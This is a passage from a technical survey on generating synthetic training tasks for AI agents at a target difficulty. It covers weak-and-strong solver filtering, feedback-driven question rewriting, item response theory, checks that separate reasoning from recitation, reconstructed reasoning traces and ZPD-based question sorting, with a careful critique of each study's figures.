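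An orchestrating model, Kimi-K2.6, prompts a "challenger" to write a question, a reference answer and a scoring guide from a source document. A weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, and a strong one, Qwen3.5-397B, then answer the question, and a judge model scores their answers from 0 to 1. If the scores miss the target, the orchestrator sends the challenger feedback on what went wrong and prompts it for another question. The weak solver is also the model trained on the results.

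For questions about computer-science papers, each solver made three attempts. The orchestrator accepted a question if the strong solver averaged at least 0.65, the weak solver averaged less than 0.5, and the gap was at least 0.2. The same approach produced the opposite problem on legal documents, as these averages show.

| | Computer science: one prompt | Computer science: after the loop | Legal: one prompt | Legal: after the loop |
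|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The computer-science questions from a single prompt were too easy. The first version of a question usually called for a high-level summary, which a small model could handle, and 80% of the rejected rounds failed because the weak solver scored too well. Later versions covered specific steps of an algorithm or particular numbers in the paper. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. Kulikov and colleagues held out 100 accepted questions and tested them afresh, and the untrained weak model scored only 0.366, so the earlier low scores were not just bad luck in three attempts.

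The legal questions were too hard, and on many of them the weak solver scored zero in at least four of five attempts. The thresholds from computer science would have accepted most of these questions because the weak solver's score was low and the gap was large. Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge model that read the pattern of attempts and decided whether a question suited group-relative training. The gap shrank, but the typical spread among the weak solver's scores on a question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points out of 100.

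The duplicate-order task shows why a large gap between the strong model's success rate and the learner's is a poor target by itself. Suppose the learner solves the missing-number version half the time and the strong model solves it 90% of the time, a gap of 0.4. On the office furniture task, the learner never succeeds and the strong model succeeds 60% of the time. The gap is larger, at 0.6, but eight attempts by the learner produce no success to compare with its failures. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because it occurs both when the two models always solve a task and when they always fail because the stored refund is on the wrong card.

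In group-relative training, questions from the loop raised scores more than the same number of ordinary questions. After training on 1,300 computer-science examples from the loop, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.774 on a test of ordinary questions, compared with 0.727 after training on ordinary examples and 0.630 before training. On PRBench-Legal, an outside test of 500 prompts, training on 2,800 examples from the loop led to a score of 0.441, compared with 0.377 for 2,800 ordinary ones. The untrained 397-billion-parameter model scored 0.404.

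The third experiment, on scientific reasoning, also varied the number of examples. On a test drawn from both kinds of data, training on 9,000 examples from the loop raised accuracy by 3.20 points, from 68.66%. Training on 9,000 ordinary examples raised it by 2.42 points, and training on all 18,000 by 2.70, so adding the ordinary examples to the loop's did not help. The order was the same on an outside set of 2,113 problems, but the gains were only 1.04, 0.67 and 0.74 points, close enough that another training run might reorder them.

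Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The legal loop also produced shorter questions, 900 characters instead of 1,569, which were closer in length to the PRBench prompts. About half of the improvement in scientific accuracy came from the model using fewer tokens to reason, so it ran out of room less often. The comparisons also use equal numbers of training examples but don't include the cost of making them.

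Kulikov and colleagues note that the strong solver can be the same model as the weak one, given more compute or privileged information. Wang and colleagues use hints as the privileged information. They labelled one task hard because one of three hinted attempts succeeded and none of three unhinted ones did. With so few attempts, a solver that can do a task 20% of the time without a hint would still fail all three unhinted attempts about half the time.

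### Sending the attempts back to the generator

A pass-or-fail count shows that a question is too easy but not why. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator the full record of the attempts. It generates questions about Wikipedia content that should take a set number of searches, from three to seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash both writes the questions and, as the search agent, tries to answer them.

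The search agent makes four attempts at each question. A question counts as correct if at least one attempt matches the stored answer, and as difficult enough if the shortest successful attempt used at least the target number of searches. If the question fails either test, the generator receives its own search record and the agent's records, then writes a new version.

In one example the target was four searches. The first question asked when the publisher Muktodhara held the book sale that pioneered a Bangladeshi book fair, and the agent needed fewer than four. The rewritten question left out the publisher's name and asked for the date of the first event of a fair pioneered by someone who had set up a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. The agent needed four searches to reach the same answer, 21 February 1972.

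Without feedback, 18% of questions were both correct and difficult enough. Among the easy questions in a sample of the failures, 35% had several of the needed facts in one document, 31% were so specific that they led straight to the answer, 21% could be answered with fewer searches because a single search retrieved facts from several documents, and 13% only looked complex. A generator can hardly predict these failures, because they depend on what the search tool returns.

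Feedback raised the share that met both conditions to 31%, 42% and 50% after one, two and three rounds. Writing a new question each time without feedback reached 27%, 38% and 47%. Most of the gain comes from trying again and checking the result, and the records of the attempts add three or four points. The records help more when the target number of searches is higher.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from each stage. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

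| Rounds of feedback | Test from the same generator | Musique | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 18.7 | 29.0 |
| 1 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 38.1 | 22.3 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 20.9 | 28.1 |

The test questions in Musique and FRAMES require several documents. Three rounds produced a worse model than two, and Xu and colleagues conclude that making data harder is not enough. But the drop may have another cause. The search agent's average success on the questions fell only from 80.4% after two rounds to 79.5% after three, a small change in difficulty for a four-point loss. FRAMES has 300 test questions here, so its scores have a standard error of almost three points, and nobody repeated the training runs to measure how much they vary.

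Xu and colleagues discarded questions that scored zero, meaning that none of the four attempts matched the stored answer. A model that compared the records attributed 54% of these cases to failed retrieval, 20% to other errors by the search agent, 19% to the generator, and 7% to ambiguous wording. If these attributions are correct, about three-quarters of the discarded questions were sound but too hard for that agent on those four attempts.

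### Hardening a question until an agent fails

The opposite approach starts from an easy question and makes it harder until a strong agent gets it wrong. Pandit, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Agentic Data for Web Agents with Progressive Difficulty Enhancement Mechanisms*, do this in two ways. In the first, an agent starts from a topic, such as Stanford, and searches for linked facts, such as that Stanford is in Palo Alto and that Palo Alto is in the Bay Area. A model writes a question from one chain of facts. If the agent answers it correctly, the model adds the facts from another chain and writes a harder question. The second fixes a rare entity as the answer and repeatedly disguises the clues that point to it. Both processes end when the agent's answer differs from the stored one.

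The rule as described stops at the first wrong answer, so a chance failure can end the loop. If the rewrites add no difficulty and the agent keeps a solve rate of 80%, it still has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of failing at least once in ten rounds. The loop will therefore usually end with a question labeled "hard" that the agent solves 80% of the time. Making four attempts per round and stopping only after at least three failures would reduce that chance to 24%, but would require four times as many attempts per round.

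The loop also stops whenever a rewrite makes the question faulty. To catch this, Pandit and colleagues have models vote on whether the sources support the stored answer and whether the agent's different answer is also reasonable. For example, "kilogram" and "pound" both answer a question asking for a popular unit of weight. They discard the question if the evidence the agent collected supports the agent's answer.

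Faulty questions can still get through. One example from Pandit and colleagues asks who makes the foam used in a brand of guitar bag. An agent needed 93 tool calls to reach the stored answer, Zotefoams. The question places the company's headquarters in Sherburn-in-Elmet, in Yorkshire, but Zotefoams is based in Croydon, in south London. If the clue is wrong, it may account for some of the 93 calls.

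The process produced about 12,000 questions. An agent using gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, then attempted them and produced correct trajectories for about 5,500. A modest model could therefore solve many of the questions, as one would expect if some of the original failures were accidents.

Qwen3-8B scored 45.6% on FRAMES before training and 61.1% after fine-tuning on these trajectories. It scored 53.1% after training on 7,700 trajectories from TaskCraft and 50.3% after 20,000 from another dataset, ASearcher. The hardened questions took 20 tool calls on average, about twice as many as ASearcher's and four times as many as TaskCraft's. They also covered a broader range of topics, and the experiment did not compare them with the same questions before hardening, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from hardening.

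Other generators use similar loops with different stopping rules. Chen and colleagues stop when a weaker model fails or after 30 rounds. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) diagnoses and revises each failed question until it is well supported, has one answer and reaches the required difficulty. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) keeps a synthetic question only if GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both fail it. This suits its purpose of testing web agents, but a learner about as strong as those two models would learn little from group-relative training on such questions.

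### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT, combines the results of many models on many tasks into a single scale. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and sets

P(i solves j) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% if ability is higher by one unit, 88% if it is higher by two, and 12% if it is lower by two. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties at the same time, choosing the values whose predicted chances best match the recorded successes and failures.

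In the missing-number version of the duplicate order, the learner succeeded four times out of eight, so the task's difficulty is about equal to the learner's ability. The model predicts that an agent two units stronger would solve the task 88% of the time. It also predicts that if training raises the learner's ability by two units, its success rate on a task it solved 12% of the time will rise to 50%. A developer would then need to re-estimate only the learner's ability, not the difficulty of each task.

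Item response theory and group-relative training both favor tasks with a predicted success rate of one half. At that rate, an answer gives the most information about a test-taker's ability, and reward variance is highest.

The one-parameter model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. That holds roughly for *GRADS*, where three solvers all did worse as depth increased, but it can fail when agents have different tools. A planning problem that a coding agent solves with a short script may be very hard for an agent that has to click through a web page. The method also cannot detect broken tasks, because it assigns a very high difficulty to any task that no model solves.

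### Predicting difficulty without running the agent

The basic theory needs results from attempts at a task to estimate its difficulty, so it cannot rate a newly written one. Ge and colleagues instead predict difficulty from features of the task itself. They first fit difficulties for tasks that agents had already attempted, using public records from four coding benchmarks. They then trained a linear model to predict those difficulties from the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and the reference solution. Some of the inputs were a language model's grades for each task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

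They also treat an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the language model and one for the harness. This lets them combine leaderboards that share few complete agents but many models and harnesses. For untested pairings of a known model and a known harness, the predictions were nearly as good as those from a statistical model fitted to all the results.

The accuracy measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. The baseline predicts each agent's average success rate for every task. The upper limit comes from a model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted.

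| Tasks to predict | Baseline | Task features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro, trained on other benchmarks | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO, trained on other benchmarks | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software tasks, and GSO tests whether agents can make programs faster. The features close about half the distance to the upper limit in the best case and less than a third in most others. Information beyond the problem statement helped on every benchmark, though only slightly on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A generator that works from the solution already has all this information.

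A predictor that orders tasks well by difficulty is useful for discarding tasks that are clearly too easy or too hard, but its estimated solve rates may still be inaccurate. Calibration requires knowing whether a given learner will solve a task 10% or 50% of the time. Ge and colleagues also trained on tasks that people had checked. Synthetic tasks have more faults and shortcuts, and a predictor may rate a task as hard because its reference solution is long, even when an agent can reach the answer in one search.

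Estimating the learner's ability still requires actual attempts. Ge and colleagues tested an adaptive method that starts from the predicted ability of a model and harness, chooses the most informative task next and updates the estimate after each result. Before any attempts, the prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks. They describe the predicted difficulties for a benchmark that no agent has attempted as a coarse first estimate, to be refined once results are available.

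## Telling reasoning from recitation

A learner that solves a task in four of eight attempts may be working out the answer and making mistakes half the time, or it may be reciting a half-remembered answer. Reciting means answering from memorized text or a familiar pattern without working through the problem given. The solve rate is the same in both cases, and group-relative training treats them alike, but reinforcing a memory does little for tasks the learner has not seen.

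A task that is hard for people can require only recall from a model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the example of an exam question about a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Few people could answer it, but a model trained on medical textbooks only has to recall that cisplatin damages hearing and how the drug works.

A trajectory can also look like reasoning without having produced the answer. On this question, Claude Opus wrote two steps and GPT-5.4 wrote five, and both answered correctly. Deleting any one step left the answer unchanged, so the paper calls these steps decorative. The test does not prove that no reasoning took place, since a model may be able to work out a missing step from the others, but it does show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the written steps produced it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence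 of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a significant gap between how often models answer correctly and how often their reasoning is faithful, though the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. Learners trained on synthetic tasks are often small, so they are the most likely to have this gap.

### Classic problems with one condition changed

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu et al., 2025) measured recitation with school-level puzzles. Seventeen annotators collected simple problems from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle sets, then changed a condition in each. The altered problem had to look almost the same as the original, need a completely different solution and have only one reasonable answer. Changing only the numbers did not count, because models handle new numbers well. The test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image-based problems,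 all in Chinese.

In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

Yan and colleagues ran 23 language models on the text problems, five times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Scores fell by 52 points on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

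| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with an instruction to read literally | Altered, with that instruction and the solved original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 38.5 |

The models might have taken the changed condition for a typo. A test of this explanation added a prompt that guaranteed the problem was correct and told the model to follow its literal wording. The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points. The prompt also lowered some scores on the original problems, where Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 82% to 44%. Some models read so literally that they disputed what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

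Examples helped a little more. Among nine representative models, showing the original problem with its solution raised scores on the altered one by 5 points on average, and showing five other altered problems raised them by 10. Extended reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 26.8% without it and 25.1% with it. The models did worst on the 32 altered text problems that have no solution. Without extra prompting, none of them recognized more than 15% of these as unsolvable.

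Yan and colleagues chose original problems that leading models already solved well, which exaggerates the gap somewhat but can hardly account for a 52-point difference. A more important limit for training is that they used the pairs to test finished models, not to filter or generate training data. The results show that recitation was common, but not that a model trained on fewer tasks solvable by recitation would reason better.

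The results on the altered problems suggest a difficulty for group-relative training. Scores stayed low even when a model needed only one success in five tries. Many groups of attempts at such problems would therefore contain only the same recited mistake.

### How 2026 models do on altered problems

Models from 2026 still recite when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 91% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had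 looked for a trick that was not there.

The researchers also gave the riddles to 100 people, who scored 50.5% on the real ones and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered riddles were therefore easier, at least for people. RoR-Bench's main comparison does not establish this for its own problems. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped least and was 91% overall.

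Another test linked the errors to memorization. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

*The Riddle Riddle* leaves open how these models do when they reason at length first, because it ran none of them in that mode. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) has a similar limit. Its main question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and six of seven models preferred walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. It measured the probability of each answer directly after the prompt, which left no room for reasoning. Even reasoning models sometimes override an unusual instruction and solve the familiar version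 of the problem, according to *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), though the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Attempts without tools

Before using a task, a generator can check in several ways whether the learner could solve it by recitation. The simplest is to see whether the learner still answers correctly without tools. Shi and colleagues run this check with a model on the atomic tasks in *TaskCraft*.

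If the learner succeeds without tools, it did not need the searches the task was meant to require. It may have remembered the answer, guessed it from a short list of possibilities, or worked it out from the question.

If the learner fails to answer from memory, the task may still need no reasoning, because the first search result could state the answer. A few failures are also weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer, because a learner that recalls a fact only occasionally can easily miss it several times in a row. The learner itself has to take the test, since a stronger model may know many facts that the learner does not.

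This check is useless for the duplicate-order task. No model can cancel an order without the shop's tools, so every version of the task passes, including the one in which the customer gives the order number.

### Altered conditions

The method behind RoR-Bench also works as a check on a single task. The generator changes one condition so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, and the learner attempts both versions.

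To tell reasoning from recitation, a question needs a familiar answer that differs from the correct one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) ensures this in a template that asks how long N machines take to make N widgets if M machines take T minutes to make M widgets. The correct answer is T, because each machine makes one widget in T minutes. The tempting answer is N, so the paper rejects any draw in which N equals T.

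In the duplicate order example, the customer could instead ask to cancel the earlier order, perhaps because it has the wrong address. A model that has learned to always cancel the later order will fail. A solution-first generator can produce this variant easily, since it only has to run the cancellation tool on the other order and store the result.

Weaker alterations to a problem rule out less memorization. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) put new names and numbers into grade-school maths problems, and the accuracy of three models fell by 4.6, 0.7 and 1.8 points. A learner that solves such a variant has not simply memorized the answer, but it may have memorized the solution template. The paper also reports that it could not rule out that the variants were in the models' training data.

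Rewording can matter more for agents. *Reveree* (2026) renamed hacking challenges and paraphrased their descriptions without changing the challenges themselves. On one public set, picoCTF, solve rates moved by at most 5 points. On another, NYU-CTF, renaming lowered solve rates by 7.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 18.8 for OpenAI's Codex and 30 for GPT-5.

Part of these drops may be chance, because the researchers reran each model only on challenges it had solved the first time. A model that solves a challenge 80% of the time would fail a fifth of such reruns even without rewording. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Puzzling-Bench*, using puzzles from an online forum. When two models attempted about 210 puzzles twice with identical prompts, between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from solved to unsolved, roughly 5% to 9% of those solved the first time. A drop of 7.7 points is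 within that range, but a drop of 30 is well outside it. Rerunning the unaltered task as a control would separate chance from the effect of rewording.

A model can also fail the altered version for reasons other than recitation. The new version may be harder or ambiguous, or the model may reject it because of its form. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, while other closed models generally did well. The paper attributes this to Claude mistaking the garbled text for an attack. If so, its failures are weak evidence about whether it could do the mathematics. Solving both versions when their answers differ is clearer evidence of reasoning, because no single memorized answer fits both.

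### Sources newer than the training data

A generator can write tasks from documents published after the learner's training cutoff, so the learner cannot have memorized them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether models do worse on such material, using puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a site where people post puzzles and confirm the right answers. They ran nine models on 255 puzzles, including 56 posted since 1 May 2026.

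All nine models scored lower on the new puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 points. This looks like memorization of the older puzzles, but the newer ones may simply be harder. Three of the models have training data that runs into June 2026 and may include some of the new puzzles, yet two of those three, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had two of the three largest drops, at 24 and 16 points. There are only 56 new puzzles, and only the three largest drops exceed twice their standard errors. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate exposure from difficulty.

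A lower score on new material is weak evidence that the learner recited its answers on old material. A high score on new material rules out memorized text, provided the source is not a repost, but a new riddle can follow an old pattern and a new article can repeat old facts. Data invented by a generator always passes this check because it has never been published, but a learner may still have seen hundreds of requests like those of an invented customer.

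### Removing a needed piece of evidence

One way to test whether a learner uses the evidence a task supposedly depends on is to delete that evidence and have the learner attempt the whole task without it. *GRADS* applies a similar deletion test to the claims in its question plans rather than to the whole task.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the images from 100 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 64.5% to 28.1%. The remaining successes may not be due to recall, since GPT-6.1 Sol, without images, scored 31.6% on puzzles posted after its training data ended and 25.5% on those from 2020 or earlier. These samples are small, at 20 and 49 puzzles, but they suggest that the text alone was often enough. Solving a puzzle after evidence is removed shows that the model did not need that evidence, but finding out why takes another check.

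When a model fails after evidence is removed from a question, the drop in accuracy can overstate how much the evidence mattered. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Muse Glimmer 30B's most common answer then made up 96% to 99% of its responses, compared with 51% to 64% on the intact text. This drift toward a single answer caused part of the drop in accuracy, and correcting for it recovered up to 10 points.

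In the missing-number version of the duplicate order, the generator could blank out the item details in the tool's replies. The agent then can't tell which two of three similar chairs match, so it should ask the customer instead of cancelling anything. If it still cancels the right order in most attempts, something else reveals the answer, such as the order's position in the list. If it cancels orders at random, it is guessing, much as the models in RoR-Bench made up solutions to unsolvable problems.

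### Reasoning written after the action

These checks apply to tasks, but supervised fine-tuning also trains on the reasoning in a trajectory, and sometimes that reasoning was written after the agent acted. Companies often withhold the reasoning of their strongest models, and records of people's work contain only what they did. Training on actions alone can make a model worse. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on actions without reasoning, and the share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks it solved fell from 18.4% to 3.3%.

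A synthesis model writes the missing reasoning afterwards. It receives the task, the earlier actions and observations, and the recorded action, but not the result of that action, and writes reasoning that could have led to the action. Its training data came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which continued from 70,724 points in other trajectories, writing its own reasoning and then its own action. The synthesis model learned to produce that reasoning from the history and the action.

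One way to judge the result is by how predictable it makes the recorded action. If h is the history, r the reasoning and a the action, made up of tokens a₁ to a_m, the score is

ℓ(a | h, r) = −Σ log p(a_j | h, r, a₁ … a_{j−1}),

and a lower score means a more predictable action. Zhu and colleagues show candidates that beat the original reasoning on this score while containing arithmetic errors or misreading the state of the system. This is easy to see with the duplicate order. Reasoning that ends "so I will cancel the later order" makes that cancellation highly predictable, even if it begins by confusing the two chairs.

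They therefore check the reasoning against the agent's history in several steps. A model first judges whether the reasoning could reasonably lead to the action, given that history. Another step splits the reasoning into units, each stating a problem or a plan along with the analysis behind it. A verifier model, Qwen3.8-27B, then checks whether earlier observations support each unit, whether its facts and arithmetic are right, and whether a plan presents an expected result as something the agent has already seen. Every unit must pass. If eight attempts all fail, the action stays in the training data but the learner does not train on the reasoning for that step.

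Checking the reasoning improved scores only when it was judged unit by unit. On 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, a 4-billion-parameter learner scored 31.3% with no check, 30.6% when a model judged each piece of reasoning as a whole, and 37.3% with the unit-by-unit check. The whole-text judge was inconsistent and would accept a piece of reasoning on one reading and reject it on another.

On the full Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same learner rose from 18.4% to 27.0%, close to the 28.5% it reached with the original reasoning. A competing method that picked reasoning by the predictability of the action scored 13.1%. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On GAIA, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.0%, while the original reasoning raised it to 47.9%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to models that never submitted a final answer. They report that their data recovered 68% of the gain from the original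 reasoning, averaged over eight measures, but they counted the GAIA decline as zero. Counting it as a loss lowers the average to about 61%.

The check can show that reasoning agrees with what the agent had seen, but not that the reasoning produced the action. If the recorded agent cancelled the right chair by luck, without ever opening the item details, reasoning that describes comparing the fabrics would fail because no observation supports it. But reasoning such as "the newest order is probably the duplicate" might pass, since it is plausible and includes no invented observations, and training on it would teach the learner to guess. With the best version of the method, 99.8% of steps had acceptable reasoning within eight attempts, so the check rarely marks an action as unjustified.

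Reasoning written after an action can still be good training material, because the learner will write its own reasoning before it acts and can use that reasoning to guide the action. Variety matters too. When Zhu and colleagues increased the randomness of the synthesis model, the learner's score on the 50 tasks rose from 31.3% to 38.0%, although the share of steps with accepted reasoning barely changed.

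### How synthetic data become heavy in recall

Models that generate questions tend to write recall questions unless they are steered toward other kinds. The easiest question to write about a document asks for a fact the document states, and that fact is also convenient to store as the answer.

Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertGenQA*, measured the tendency with Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. They ran MDCure, a pipeline that writes questions from fixed prompt templates, on 43 documents from the US railway safety regulator. GPT-4o classified about 39% of the questions as "Remember". The 147 questions that experts had written for the same documents were spread more evenly over the levels, as were questions from generators given some expert questions as examples.

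In the shop, "What status must an order have before the agent can cancel it?" is a "Remember" question because the answer, "pending", is in the policy. Deciding whether the customer's second chair qualifies for cancellation requires applying that rule.

The 39% figure comes from applying MDCure's method to railway documents, not from the released MDCure data, and it depends on how one model classified the questions. Bloom's levels also describe what a question requires of a person, which may differ from what it requires of an agent. An agent may have to search at length for a fact it has never seen, and it may answer an "analysis" question by reciting an analysis that appears in many textbooks.

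Common filters can make the imbalance worse. Shahgir and colleagues had a model answer each question ten times, scored the answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, and compared the best and worst scores. The gap was smallest for MDCure's questions, probably because simple questions produce consistent answers. A pipeline that keeps only questions with consistent answers will therefore tend to favour recall. Reward models are also unreliable for scoring the questions themselves, since merely rephrasing synthetic questions to sound human raised their scores sharply.

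The researchers then trained a small search model on each set of questions and measured how often it ranked the right passage first for the experts' questions. The rate was 24.0% before training, 27.6% after training on 8,030 MDCure questions, and 37.0% after training on 7,140 questions from their own generator, which uses expert examples and works through a list of topics. Recall alone does not explain the difference, because MDCure's questions also covered fewer of the documents' topics (63% against 94%), and finding passages is a different skill from reasoning over them.

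### Where recall is wanted

Recall can be useful. A doctor needs to know the side effects of cisplatin, because they can't be derived from a patient's records. An agent likewise works faster if it already knows what a zip code is and what a database query looks like. Recall becomes a problem when the facts depend on the environment. An agent that has memorized that only pending orders can be cancelled will make mistakes in a shop that also lets customers cancel shipped ones, so it should read the policy each time.

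Recall questions and reasoning questions need different training. If the learner does not know a fact and has no tool to look it up, all its attempts fail, and group-relative training has no successful attempt to reinforce. Text or worked answers that state the fact can teach it. Chen and colleagues therefore use recall questions for further pre-training instead of discarding them.

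## Difficulty control based on the zone of proximal development

Chen and colleagues separate recall questions from harder ones using a rule based on the zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of how children learn.

### What Vygotsky meant

The usual English definition comes from *Mind in Society*, a 1978 collection of Vygotsky's writings. It defines the zone as the distance between what a child can solve alone and what they can solve "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers".

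Vygotsky imagines two ten-year-olds who, working alone, both solve problems typical of eight-year-olds. An adult then helps them by demonstrating a solution, asking leading questions, or starting a problem for them to finish. With this help, one child can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test would give both children the same score, but the first has a zone of proximal development of four years and the second has a zone of one year.

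Vygotsky concluded that teaching should go beyond what a child can already do, because the child will later do alone what they now do with help. *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic* describes this as matching guidance to abilities that are still "ripening". Help has limits, however. A child stuck on an arithmetic problem may understand at once when the teacher solves it on the blackboard, but will not follow a problem in higher mathematics no matter how often the teacher goes through it.

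Finding a child's zone therefore means helping that child and seeing what changes. Some critics call this a "methodological paradox", because teaching in the present is meant to reveal future abilities.

Education scholars have long complained that people use the term loosely. Seth Chaiklin argued in 2003 that Vygotsky's concept is more precise than its popular version and concerns how teaching a subject affects a child's general mental development. *ZBR and ZPD* quotes him as writing that the zone is "not a main or central concept" in Vygotsky's theory of child development. The same article reports little sign of a better understanding almost 15 years later. *One More Time on the Zone of Proximal Development* criticizes the standard English definition, which goes back to a 1935 text, and notes that Vygotsky never finished developing the concept.

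If Chaiklin's reading of Vygotsky is right, a rule for choosing training questions shares little with Vygotsky's theory beyond the name. The rule may still work, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments that train models.

### How AgentFrontier writes and sorts questions

*Expanding the Capability Frontier of LLM Agents with ZPD-Guided Data Synthesis* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, gives the fullest account of the pipeline. A model first cleans a million public documents and condenses them into short passages. For each passage, the pipeline finds the ten most similar ones and looks for groups of three in which every pair has a similarity score above 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 then writes a question from the three passages together, so that the answer should draw on more than one text.

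Next, DeepSeek-R1 refines the question using web search, academic paper search, a browser and a Python interpreter. In each round, it adds background knowledge, makes the question about a more general principle, checks and sharpens the facts, or introduces a calculation. Refinement ends when a weaker solver fails the question or after 30 rounds, and takes 7.81 rounds on average.

In one example, the initial question is which test confirms weakness in certain hip muscles. The final version describes a 70 kg patient whose pelvis drops 20 degrees when they stand on one leg, and the task is to calculate how much of its nerve signal one muscle must have lost. This version includes every rule needed to answer it, so it requires no search engine, although it looks much harder. Each 15 degrees of drop corresponds to a 25% loss of force, so 20 degrees corresponds to 33.3%. The muscle provides 40%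 of the total force, so it has lost 33.3/40, or 83.3%. The patient's weight and two other figures in the question are not used. Refinement can evidently make a question longer without making it require more research, so the solvers that check the result are important.

The weaker solver is DeepSeek-R1 without tools, and the stronger one is DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools. GPT-4o judges their answers. If the weaker solver answers a question correctly, the question goes into a pool for further pre-training. If it fails, the stronger solver gets three attempts, and the question goes to fine-tuning if any of them succeeds. Questions that neither solver answers correctly go to human reviewers and never enter the training data. The pipeline also drops questions that closely resemble ones already accepted, which removes about 30%.

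Graduate students examined 200 of the questions that neither solver answered correctly and judged 10.5% of them defective. In 71% of cases the stronger solver had a sound plan but made a mistake carrying it out, and in 18.5% it never found a workable plan. The true share of defective questions may be higher. In one case that the reviewers attributed to solver error, the question asked for the minimum distance between two chemical groups in a certain protein structure. The solver found a relevant paper and answered 3.6 ångströms, while the stored answer was more than 5.5. Chen and colleagues explain that the solver should have considered a different biological context discussed elsewhere in the same paper, but the question doesn't mention that context, so it may have been ambiguous.

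The stronger solver could also have solved some of the rejected questions. On 1,000 candidates, it solved 29.5% with one attempt, 40.0% with up to three and 48.9% with up to eight. With five more attempts, it would therefore have solved about 15% of the questions that it failed three times. In a sample of 200 accepted questions, over 96.5% passed inspection for both the question and the solution.

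Chen and colleagues estimate that an accepted question costs $0.78, with $0.24 for refinement and $0.54 for verification. They get the verification cost by dividing the $0.18 cost of verifying one candidate by the 33% pass rate. But failed candidates are refined too, so the refinement cost should also be divided by the pass rate, which brings the total to about $1.27. Even that may be too low, since the estimate counts only 3.32 model calls for all three verification attempts, which is the average number of rounds in a single trajectory.

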